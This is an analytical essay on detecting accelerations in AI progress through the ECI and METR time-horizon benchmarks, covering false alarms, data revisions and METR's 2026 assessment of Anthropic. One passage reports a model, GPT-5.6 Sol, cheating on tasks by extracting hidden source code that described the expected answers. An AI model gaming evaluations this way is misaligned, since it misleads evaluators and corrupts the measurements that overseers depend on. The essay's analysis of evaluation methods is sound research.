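The mix of tests in the ECI changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which were also the new models' strengths. Because the ECI summarises all skills in one score, adding these tests brings it closer to a measure of reasoning. A model that improved a lot in reasoning but little elsewhere would then rise faster on the index than it would have with the old mix.

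Benchmarks from 2024 or later also have estimated slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so the same gain in capability produces a larger gain in score. Either a shift towards the skills of reasoning models or a narrower range of difficulty within each new benchmark would make the slopes steeper.

METR's tasks could produce a similar distortion. The suite combines very short tasks, which take people seconds, with longer ones. A long task requires many steps to go right, so a small improvement in each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the task. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up once models had mastered most of the short tasks and their results depended mainly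 on the long ones. This transition happened close to the apparent break in the time horizon trend.

The results for the other two metrics also fit this explanation. WeirdML V2 is a single test with a relatively shallow slope, and it showed no acceleration. Three of the main mathematics tests came out in 2024 or later and have steeper slopes than the older MATH Level 5, so the mathematics index could have the same problem as the ECI.

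The ECI partly addresses this objection by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks don't automatically raise the capability scores of the models that take them. This correction works if all benchmarks follow an S-curve of the same basic shape and measure the same general ability, and if enough models have taken both old and new tests. The objection applies to the extent that these conditions fail. New benchmarks cannot explain the acceleration in the time horizon, because METR gives all models the same kind of tasks. If that acceleration is also a distortion, it must have a different cause that happened to begin in the same year.

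The agreement between the time horizon and the ECI is still weaker evidence of a break because the same change in the tests may have distorted both. Suppose the time horizon alone had a likelihood ratio of 5.7 for a break, the same as the ECI. If the two were independent, their combined ratio would be about 32, enough to raise a 10 percent prior to 78 percent. If the same change in the tests affected both, the combined ratio could be little more than 5.7, which would raise the prior to only about 39 percent. To settle the question, researchers would need broad tests that stayed the same and covered both weak models from 2022 and strong ones from 2026. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range.

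### The delay before publication

METR published the first sign of the change in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues noted that time horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, but their estimate for the recent period depended on only six models. Detecting rapid accelerations is one intended use of the method behind the ECI, but Ho and colleagues published that method only in 2025, so the ECI could not have provided an earlier warning.

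The data behind the April 2024 estimate include a model from 17 December 2025, so Epoch AI published the estimate at least 20 months after the break. If the change began with reasoning models in September 2024, the delay was still at least 15 months. The comparison with smooth curves followed in April 2026, two years after the estimated break. By November 2026, the faster pace had become the baseline trend. According to thezvi, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 in its investigation of Anthropic.

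## How soon would a doubling of the pace show in benchmark scores?

Epoch AI published its estimate of the 2024 speed-up at least 20 months after the pace changed. By then, Ho and colleagues had reported that the method behind the ECI could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. They based that figure on simulated data, in which they knew when the pace had changed. When they simulated data without any change, the same procedure gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time.

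### Simulated speed-ups

The researchers simulated a history of models and benchmarks. In the paper's example settings, capability rises by 0.35 units a year between 2020 and 2030. They then multiply this rate by a chosen factor from a chosen date, such as the start of 2027. Individual models vary randomly around the trend, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.

The example has 600 models, released at random dates over the decade, and 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks start half a unit harder than the models can manage and get harder at the old rate throughout. Each model has scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5 percent or above 95 percent. They then estimate the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, as they would with real data.

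The detection rule mainly uses the frontier models. The researchers fit a trend with one bend and estimate the bend's date from the data. They count a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made little difference. The paper's main text lists speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, but its appendix lists 2.5 and 5, so it is hard to match the results to one design.

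The false-alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that sequential testing could make it more reliable. They recommend using their method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. In their less cautious summary for Epoch AI's website, they write that they can "reliably" detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, and they leave out the false-alarm rate.

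The simulated world is also easier to observe than the real one. It has 60 new models a year, or 10 to 15 every two to three months, all on the same trend. Real developers release many models that are well behind the frontier. A real model also enters the analysis only after testers have run it on at least four benchmarks, which can add to the delay. Each simulated model has a single capability, so the simulation leaves out the differences between skills that make real scores harder to summarise.

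### A ratio of 1.95

In real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold for an acceleration was 2, so the break did not qualify.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the ECI scale, are 0.84 of the paper's units apart, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The two slopes are therefore roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year, almost the same as in Epoch AI's later estimate. In that estimate, the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, so the difference between 1.95 and 2 does not matter in practice. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

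A threshold of 2 would also miss about half of all doublings, however long the series, because when the true ratio is exactly 2, random errors are about as likely to put the estimate below 2 as above it. A threshold of 1.5 would catch more doublings but give even more false alarms.

The data for this test ran to November 2025, 19 months after the break, so it couldn't show how early the rule would have worked. Another exercise in the paper comes closer to showing this. The researchers used the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, to forecast the next year. They picked this date because it was the worst one for the forecast, yet the old trend only slightly underestimated the models that followed. For much of that year, the evidence of a faster pace would have been a series of models slightly above the forecast.

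### The error of a new slope

How small such gaps are compared with the noise can be worked out for a simplified case. The calculation is original here and doesn't come from Ho and colleagues. Suppose an observer knows when the pace changed and where the index stood on that date, and has to estimate only the new slope. If t is the time since the change and y is the number of points gained by then, the best estimate is

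slope = Σty / Σt²

Later readings get more weight because the index has had more time to move. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope is s/√(Σt²). With n evenly spaced releases over T years, Σt² is about nT²/3, so

standard error ≈ s × √(3/n) / T

Doubling the observation period with the same number of releases halves the error in the estimated trend, while doubling the number of releases in the same period reduces it by only 29 percent. At a steady release rate, a longer period also brings more releases, so the error is inversely proportional to T^(3/2), where T is the length of the period. For example, a period four times as long cuts the error to an eighth. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues found the same relationship for trends in environmental data, such as ozone measurements, in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*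 (1998).

Now suppose the index was rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. The lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and The Decoder gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks, so one new record every seven weeks is a reasonable assumption. With an error of 2 points in each score, 95 percent of the estimates of the new pace would fall in these ranges:

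| New records | Weeks since the change | Known starting level | Unknown starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 to 59 points a year | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 14 | 17 to 43 | −11 to 71 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 to 38 | 9 to 51 |
| 4 | 28 | 25 to 35 | 17 to 43 |
| 6 | 42 | 27 to 33 | 23 to 37 |

(The table uses the exact sum of squares, because the short formula overstates the error by about a quarter when there are only three records.)

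After two to three months, the observer has one or two new records. With one record, the estimate could be anything from almost no progress to nearly four times the old pace. With two, the range only just excludes 15 points a year, even if the observer knows the date, the starting level and the old trend exactly.

Weatherhead and colleagues require a trend to be 3.3 times its standard error, which gives it a 90 percent chance of being significant at the 5 percent level. For a difference of 15 points a year, the standard error can therefore be at most about 4.5 points a year. Three records are enough to reach that precision, so a doubling takes about five months to detect. Cao and colleagues' formula for a change of slope also gives about three records if the observer accepts one false alarm in 100 readings.

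The last column is more realistic if the index may have jumped when the pace changed, as it did with the first reasoning models. The observer then has to estimate the starting level, as well as the slope, from the new records alone. In a long series, this doubles the standard error of the slope and makes the wait about 59 percent longer. A doubling would then take about eight months to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues found a similar effect in environmental series, where a sudden shift in level can lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by 50 percent or more.

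The 2024 change was smaller, about 7 points a year. By the same standard, it would take about eight months to detect with a known starting level and thirteen without one. A break in April 2024 would therefore have become detectable between December 2024 and May 2025. METR's first tentative report of faster growth in time horizons came in March 2025, within that period.

### The size of the noise

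An error of 2 points is a moderate assumption. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of scores gives intervals of 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If these are 90 percent intervals, their standard errors are about 2.7 and 3.6 points. But the record scores are less scattered than that. A straight line through eight record-setting models, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro a year later, rises by 13.5 points a year, and the scores typically differ from it by 1.2 points. Neighbouring models therefore probably share much of the error in their scores, and an error that raises or lowers all the scores equally doesn't change the slope.

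The wait for a doubling to show falls from five months to less than four if the error is 1.2 points, and rises to between seven and eight if it is 3.6. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 switch to a Bayesian model for the index, which it credits with "better-justified uncertainty estimates". These would make it easier to choose a value for s.

Errors that persist from one record to the next delay detection more than an error common to all records. In Weatherhead and colleagues' calculations, a correlation of 0.5 between successive monthly errors lengthens the wait to detect a typical trend by 44 percent, from 16.3 to 23.4 years. The same factor would lengthen a five-month wait to more than seven months, although the adjustment is rough for a series of only three or four records.

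The choice of benchmarks also introduces error. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks and refitted the index, the overall rate of progress varied between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. That is about 20 percent either way, too little to be mistaken for a doubling over several years. Developers can also tune models to particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher, or nearly 3 ECI points, on benchmarks for which AI companies had published their own results than on others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If companies suddenly began tuning their models to that extent, the index would rise about as much as it would in five weeks at the doubled pace.

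### Delay, noise and the size of the speed-up

The formula for the standard error can be turned around to give the delay. If r is the number of records a year and g is the increase in pace, then

delay ≈ [3.3 × s × √(3/r) / g]^(2/3)

The delay is therefore proportional to the noise raised to the power 2/3. Eight times as much noise makes detection take four times as long, which is close to the factor of 4.1 in Ho and colleagues' simulations. In Weatherhead and colleagues' table, the same increase in noise lengthens the wait from 2.2 to 8.9 years, also about a factor of four.

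More frequent records help less, because the delay shrinks only with the cube root of r. By this formula, a speed-up of all new models would take about 37 percent less time to detect than a speed-up of only a quarter of them, if only the models that sped up were informative. The simulated difference was 27 percent, which is reasonably close for such a simple formula.

The formula and the simulations differ on how much the size of a speed-up affects the time needed to detect it. In the formula, g equals the old rate when the pace doubles and three times the old rate when it quadruples, so a quadrupling should take about half as long to detect as a doubling. An eightfold speed-up should take just over a quarter as long as a doubling. In the simulations, a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one.

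Part of the explanation may be that a delay of two to three months can't get much shorter, since the rule needs at least a couple of new frontier models to estimate a slope. The simulation's design could also slow the detection of very large speed-ups. Its benchmarks don't get harder any faster when the models accelerate, so models improving at eight times the old pace soon score above 95 percent on the older tests, and the researchers discard those scores.

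The high false-alarm rate could have the same effect. A rule that often raises an alarm when nothing has changed will sometimes raise one soon after a real change by chance, whatever the size of the change. If many of the simulated detections happened this way, the delay of two to three months is short partly because the rule requires little evidence.

In the simplified case, where the date and starting level are known, the chance that noise alone makes the slope appear to double is 16 percent after one record and about 1 percent after two. The rule has to search for the date, which probably accounts for much of the gap between that 1 percent and its 38 percent false alarm rate.

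### What an alarm is worth

A false-alarm rate of 38 percent means that the rule gives an alarm in 38 percent of histories without a speed-up. It is not the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how rare real speed-ups are.

Suppose that 5 percent of the periods an observer watches contain a doubling of the pace, and that the rule catches 90 percent of these, which is probably high for a rule whose threshold is 2. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain a doubling, and the rule gives an alarm in 45 of them. It also gives false alarms in 361 of the other 950. Since 45 of the 406 alarms are genuine, an alarm raises the probability of a doubling from 5 percent to about 11 percent.

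In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4. The result changes with the assumed error rates:

| Real doublings caught | False-alarm rate | Probability of a doubling after an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 38% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 54% | 8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 38% | 6% | 4.1% |

If the rule does catch 90 percent of doublings, the absence of an alarm is better evidence than an alarm. Without an alarm, the probability of a doubling falls from 5 percent to below 1 percent, and the odds fall by a factor of about six. If the rule catches only half of doublings, neither an alarm nor its absence is very informative.

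An observer who applied the rule to three independent measures of AI progress, none of which had sped up, would have a 76 percent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 38 percent for a single measure. Both figures cover a whole observation period, so they can't be compared directly with an average run length, which is the average number of readings between false alarms.

These error rates would matter more if companies or regulators had to act on an alarm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research based on the rate of progress. The procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. In company safety frameworks, crossing a threshold of this type triggers stricter safety, security or governance measures. With the figures above, about eight out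 of nine alarms would trigger these measures even though the pace had not doubled.

Ho and colleagues advise looking for other evidence. After an alarm, that evidence would have to be about eight times as probable with a doubling as without one to raise the probability of a doubling to 50 percent. For an alarm alone to raise it that far, the rule would need to catch 90 percent of real doublings with a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

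## What happens to a finding when the measure itself is revised?

Statistical offices and AI testers revise old figures, but the delays and error rates calculated so far assume that published figures stay the same. A speed-up that is significant in one edition of a series can be weaker, stronger or absent in the next. Economists have long dealt with this problem, because governments publish early estimates of output within weeks and keep correcting them for years.

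### Data vintages

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, Croushore and Stark (2000) describe a collection of US vintages. They and their assistants copied figures from old publications to reconstruct what an analyst could have known in the middle of every quarter since November 1965.

The estimate of US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2 percent in May 1977, 7.5 percent by August, and 9.6 percent after a major revision in late 1980. It had fallen to 5.6 percent by February 1986 and was 5.0 percent in May 2000. Some of the changes came from better information, such as tax records that arrive a year or more late. Others came from new methods and definitions. In October 1999, for instance, the government began to count business software as investment instead of an office expense.

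Revisions change averages over several years less, but they can still greatly change a comparison between two periods. Data available in November 1995 showed US growth slowing from 3.0 percent a year in 1985–89 to 2.3 percent in 1990–94. Data available in August 1999 showed it slowing from 3.2 to 1.9 percent. The estimated slowdown almost doubled, from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, even though both periods had ended before the first estimate.

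### The trend at the end of a series

Corrections to published data are often the smaller problem. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) used eight common methods to estimate the US output gap from 1966 to 1997. The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output lies above or below its trend. For each quarter, they compared the estimate an analyst could have made at the time with one made from the data of early 2000.

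The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Depending on the method, the early and late estimates had opposite signs in 22 to 49 percent of quarters. To separate the causes, the two economists also calculated a "quasi-real" estimate, which uses the final figures but only for quarters up to the date in question. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a popular smoothing method, the typical total revision was 1.8 percentage points. Later quarters accounted for revisions of about 1.6 points because they changed the estimated trend, and corrected data accounted for about 0.7. The two parts add up to more than the total because they partly offset each other.

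The same thing happens in the twelve-quarter index used earlier to illustrate tests for a break. The last reading, 39, is 2.7 points above a straight line fitted to all twelve. Suppose the next four readings are 42, 45, 48 and 52, close to what the model with a bend predicts. A straight line fitted to all sixteen readings rises by 2.62 points a quarter instead of 2.27, and quarter 12 is now only 0.3 points above it, although no published figure has changed. An analyst who keeps refitting a single line would see the first sign of the speed-up shrink while the speed-up continued.

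Any claim about a recent break is weakened by comparing the latest readings with a trend that those readings help determine. A line fitted to twelve readings with independent errors is almost twice as uncertain at its end as at its centre, and more uncertain still if the slope may have changed.

US output growth slowed after 1973. Orphanides and van Norden assumed that analysts could not have included this break in their trends until 1977, and formal tests for a break gave a similar date. The delay was about three years, or twelve quarterly readings. The method that included the break from 1977 gave the wrong sign least often, 22 percent of the time. A single straight-line trend tied for the most wrong signs, at 49 percent. Its real-time estimates put the economy an average of 3.5 percent below trend, while its estimates from the final data put it an average of 1.3 percent above.

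*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate real-time estimate can still be informative if the revised figure falls within the estimate's stated range of error. This is true only if the range is realistic. Orphanides and van Norden calculated ranges for four of their methods, and for two of them the revisions were significantly larger than the ranges implied.

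Estimates of AI progress also change as new models arrive. In its document on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times on its own index. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's time horizon has changed in all these ways. In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite of its 2025 paper with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

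| | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
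| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The new suite lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones, so recent growth looks faster. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, two years later, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old suite and 89-fold on the new one.

Dividing the doubling time since 2019 by the doubling time since 2024 gives a rough slope ratio. The ratio is 1.8 on the old suite and 2.2 on the new one. A rule with a threshold of 2, such as the one Ho and colleagues used for capability scores, would therefore have raised an alarm only on the new suite, although the two sets of recent models largely overlap.

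METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a small part to new software for running the tests. It considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that the tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the suite measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval. METR calls this a lenient check, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks.

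The unchanged figure of 196 days since 2019 is less reassuring than it looks, because the new long-term trend uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. If the new suite would also have lowered these values, as it did for GPT-4, the combined series understates the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and makes growth after GPT-4 look faster by comparison.

### The correction of March 2026

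METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalized steep success curves, so each AI model's estimated success rate fell too gradually as tasks got longer. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through its high success rates on those tasks reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same error made the estimate too short.

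The mistake therefore made the trend too steep. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. Over two years at that pace, an error of this size raises the estimated growth rate by only about 4 percent. The change of tasks in January had a much larger effect.

Other choices have more effect on the estimates for the newest models. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowers this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent.

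Occasional failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve, which can raise the estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

The human times are uncertain too. Where METR estimates a time instead of measuring it, it thinks the estimate is within a factor of four of the true value in 80 percent of cases. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, although METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. The error made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so it could be mistaken for a recent speed-up.

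### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none take longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The added long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But in a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

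When a model solves almost everything, its horizon depends on the few tasks it fails and on how testers score them. METR (2026) ran into this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

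| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, or over 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly shorter horizon than Opus 4.6, which METR had tested four months earlier, so progress seems to have stopped. If cheating counts as success, the horizon doubled about once a month over those four months.

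METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Using the trend this way is reasonable for assessing the model's risks, but the resulting judgment can't also serve as evidence that progress has stayed on that trend.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Results of this kind don't extend the earlier series. In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks, which raise the limit of the time horizon itself. Kinniment and colleagues also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Tasks that every model fails, or that every model passes, are of little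 use for measuring the pace of progress.

### Re-estimated scores and corrected tests

Because Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so a change in the estimate for either one can shift the scores of other models. Suppose a new benchmark raises the estimate for GPT-5, widening its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.84 to 0.89 units on the index's original scale, and leaves every other model's estimate unchanged. GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition, but a later model that had scored 160 falls to 158.3. At 15 points a year, that 1.7-point drop equals about six weeks of progress.

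This kind of change rescales all the other models by the same factor, so a slope ratio estimated from many of them would hardly change. A new benchmark is more likely to affect the ratio if it changes only the distances between recent models. For example, if the existing tests are saturated, a harder one can widen the gaps between the leading models, and a speed-up may appear in the index months after their release.

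Testers also correct individual benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. Mixing scores from before and after such a correction can create a false break. Suppose one in five problems on a test has a wrong answer key, and successive models can solve 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the problems. On the faulty test, they score 16, 32, 48 and 64 percent. If the testers fix the answers before the fourth model arrives and don't re-score the first three, the published scores are 16, 32, 48 and 80 percent. The last gain is twice as large as the ones before it, although progress was steady.

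### False breaks and hidden ones

These examples involve four problems: random error, revision, redefinition and saturation. A revision corrects a figure for the same quantity, while a redefinition changes the quantity being measured.

| Problem | How it can create a false break | How it can hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Several recent readings are too high by chance | Low readings offset the first gains |
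| Revision | The series combines corrected and uncorrected figures | The first published figures are too low |
| Redefinition | The new tasks favour recent models | The new tasks favour older models |
| Saturation | A few remaining tasks produce a very long time horizon | The best models all score near the maximum |

More readings reduce random error, but they don't correct for a redefinition that affects every reading. Confidence intervals can get narrower while the slope changes, as happened with Time Horizon 1.1. A redefinition is easiest to spot when it applies only to new readings, because the break then falls on the date of the change. The US Census Bureau's rewording of its question about firms' use of AI is an example from adoption data. If testers also re-score the old models, no date stands out, and readers can see the effect only by comparing the two versions.

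On a test with a maximum score, saturation mainly hides progress. A speed-up that begins when the best models score 95 percent can add at most 5 points. METR's time horizon has no maximum, because the fitted curve can extend beyond the longest task. Saturation can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests on real-time data

Anyone who reports a break can check whether it appears in more than one version of the data, if the old versions still exist. METR keeps both versions of the time horizon on its website, along with the raw data and a dated list of changes. Croushore and Stark used their vintages to repeat well-known economic studies on newer data. Some results held up well, but others changed.

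Re-scoring old models on new tasks prevents many false breaks, but it can become impossible once companies withdraw those models. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It ran an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before they too became unavailable. A single conversion factor can't replace these tests, because the change among models that METR scored on both suites ranged from a fall of 57 percent to a rise of 55 percent. Retesting also takes METR at least one to two weeks for each model.

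To test how a detection rule would have performed, an analyst has to give it only the data available on each past date. Cutting off today's ECI series in 2024 is not enough, because its earlier scores also reflect benchmarks that appeared later. Like Orphanides and van Norden's quasi-real estimate, the shortened series leaves out the effect of revisions. The simulations behind the 38 percent false-alarm rate also include no corrected tests or changed definitions, so the rate could be higher in real use. It would also help to record the baseline trend, with its version and date, before new results arrive, so that later readings cannot shift the trend used to judge them.

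The ECI has no vintages from before 2025, but an analyst could reconstruct approximate ones from the dates when testers published each benchmark result, much as Croushore and Stark reconstructed theirs from old government publications.

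## Did progress speed up again in 2026?

By the spring of 2026, AI developers and analysts were used to the faster pace that began in 2024, and the question was whether progress had sped up again. In April, Anthropic published a system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview that estimated how much faster the company's models had recently been improving. The slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it, was 1.86 with the breakpoint at one model and 4.28 with it at another. In November, METR estimated the ratio for Anthropic's models at 1.9, using scores from models that the company hadn't released.

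### One new model, two slope ratios

An invented index shows how a single model can produce such a spread. The record has been rising by 1 point a month, and every model so far has been exactly on the trend. Then a new model appears two months after the last one and scores 8 points more, when the trend predicted a gain of 2. The analyst measures the new slope by connecting the model at the breakpoint with the new one:

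| Time from breakpoint to new model | Gain | Slope ratio | 95 percent range | Ratio if the new model had scored 2 points less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 points | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 months | 14 points | 1.75 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 14 months | 20 points | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 1.3 |

(The ranges assume a known old rate and an independent error of 2 points in each of the two scores.)

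The new model is 6 points above the old trend in every row. The ratio depends on how many months the analyst spreads those points over:

slope ratio = 1 + e / (gT)

Here e is the new model's lead over the old trend, g is the old rate and T is the time since the breakpoint. If Anthropic's earlier models had all been on trend, its two ratios would mean that one period was 3.8 times as long as the other. A late breakpoint gives a high ratio with a very large error. Moving the breakpoint earlier lowers the ratio because the new model is then averaged with months of ordinary progress.

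Neither choice can distinguish a jump from a steeper slope without results from later models. If the 6 points were a one-time jump and the index then rose at its old rate, the ratio measured from the latest breakpoint would fall from 4 to 1.75 within six months and to 1.4 within a year. If the slope had permanently doubled, the ratio would settle near 2.

### The debate in the spring

The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed several signals that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He wrote that Mythos was ahead of trend on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps. He expected the model's time horizon at 80 percent success to be about six hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two months.

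Todd offered several explanations that didn't require a lasting change. The result could be a fluke, and one uncertain reading should hardly move the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so it might have just caught up. Or it might have increased its training compute (the computing power used to train a model) unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A step of that size makes capabilities arrive earlier, but a company can't repeat it every few months.

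Each explanation implies a different path for the next models. If Mythos was a fluke, they should fall back to the old line. If it reflected a jump in compute, they should stay above the line but improve at the old rate. If Anthropic was catching up, its models should improve quickly until they reach its rivals' level and then keep pace with them. These predictions could not be tested in April. With a new record every seven weeks, a doubling takes about five months to detect if the starting level is known and eight if it isn't, so a doubling that began with Mythos would have become detectable between September and December.

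### The public record to September

The public ECI gave little sign of a second speed-up. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by about 15 points a year, and Epoch AI's trend line from September 2026 rises by 14. Both figures are close to the rate since the 2024 break.

However, a record across all developers can miss a speed-up at one of them. Suppose the leading company improves by 15 points a year, and a rival 10 points behind doubles its pace from 15 to 30. The record starts rising faster only after the rival catches up, which takes eight months. Anthropic used to lag on the ECI, so the steady public record is weaker evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic than it seems.

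Naam's evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research doesn't rule out a speed-up at Anthropic either. He drew on data from OpenAI and Google but used little or none from Anthropic, because the company hadn't released comparably detailed figures. His findings do make it doubtful that a faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores would bring an equal improvement in real research.

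### METR's investigation

METR published its results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

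METR saw a much broader range of data than is available to outsiders, according to its own list, which thezvi quotes. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with histories of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. METR also saw how much code each group produced, how much the company spent on running AI agents, and what staff said in internal surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

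The central measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth before then, and tried several other ways of doing the analysis:

| Estimate | Slope ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent interval) |
| AECI, across other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
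| METR's overall judgment, October 2026 | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The last row is based on all the evidence and applies to well-specified tasks, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR said that values of 1.3 and 3 wouldn't surprise it, but didn't present them as the limits of a formal interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the project's staff shared the overall judgment.

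The 95 percent interval excludes a constant pace by a wide margin, but it doesn't account for the analyst's choices. Some reasonable choices lower the ratio to 1.1, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from no change. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the 1.9 an artifact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

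METR also listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. A slow baseline raises the ratio even if recent progress is ordinary. Further automation of research could instead make the present estimate too low. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated.

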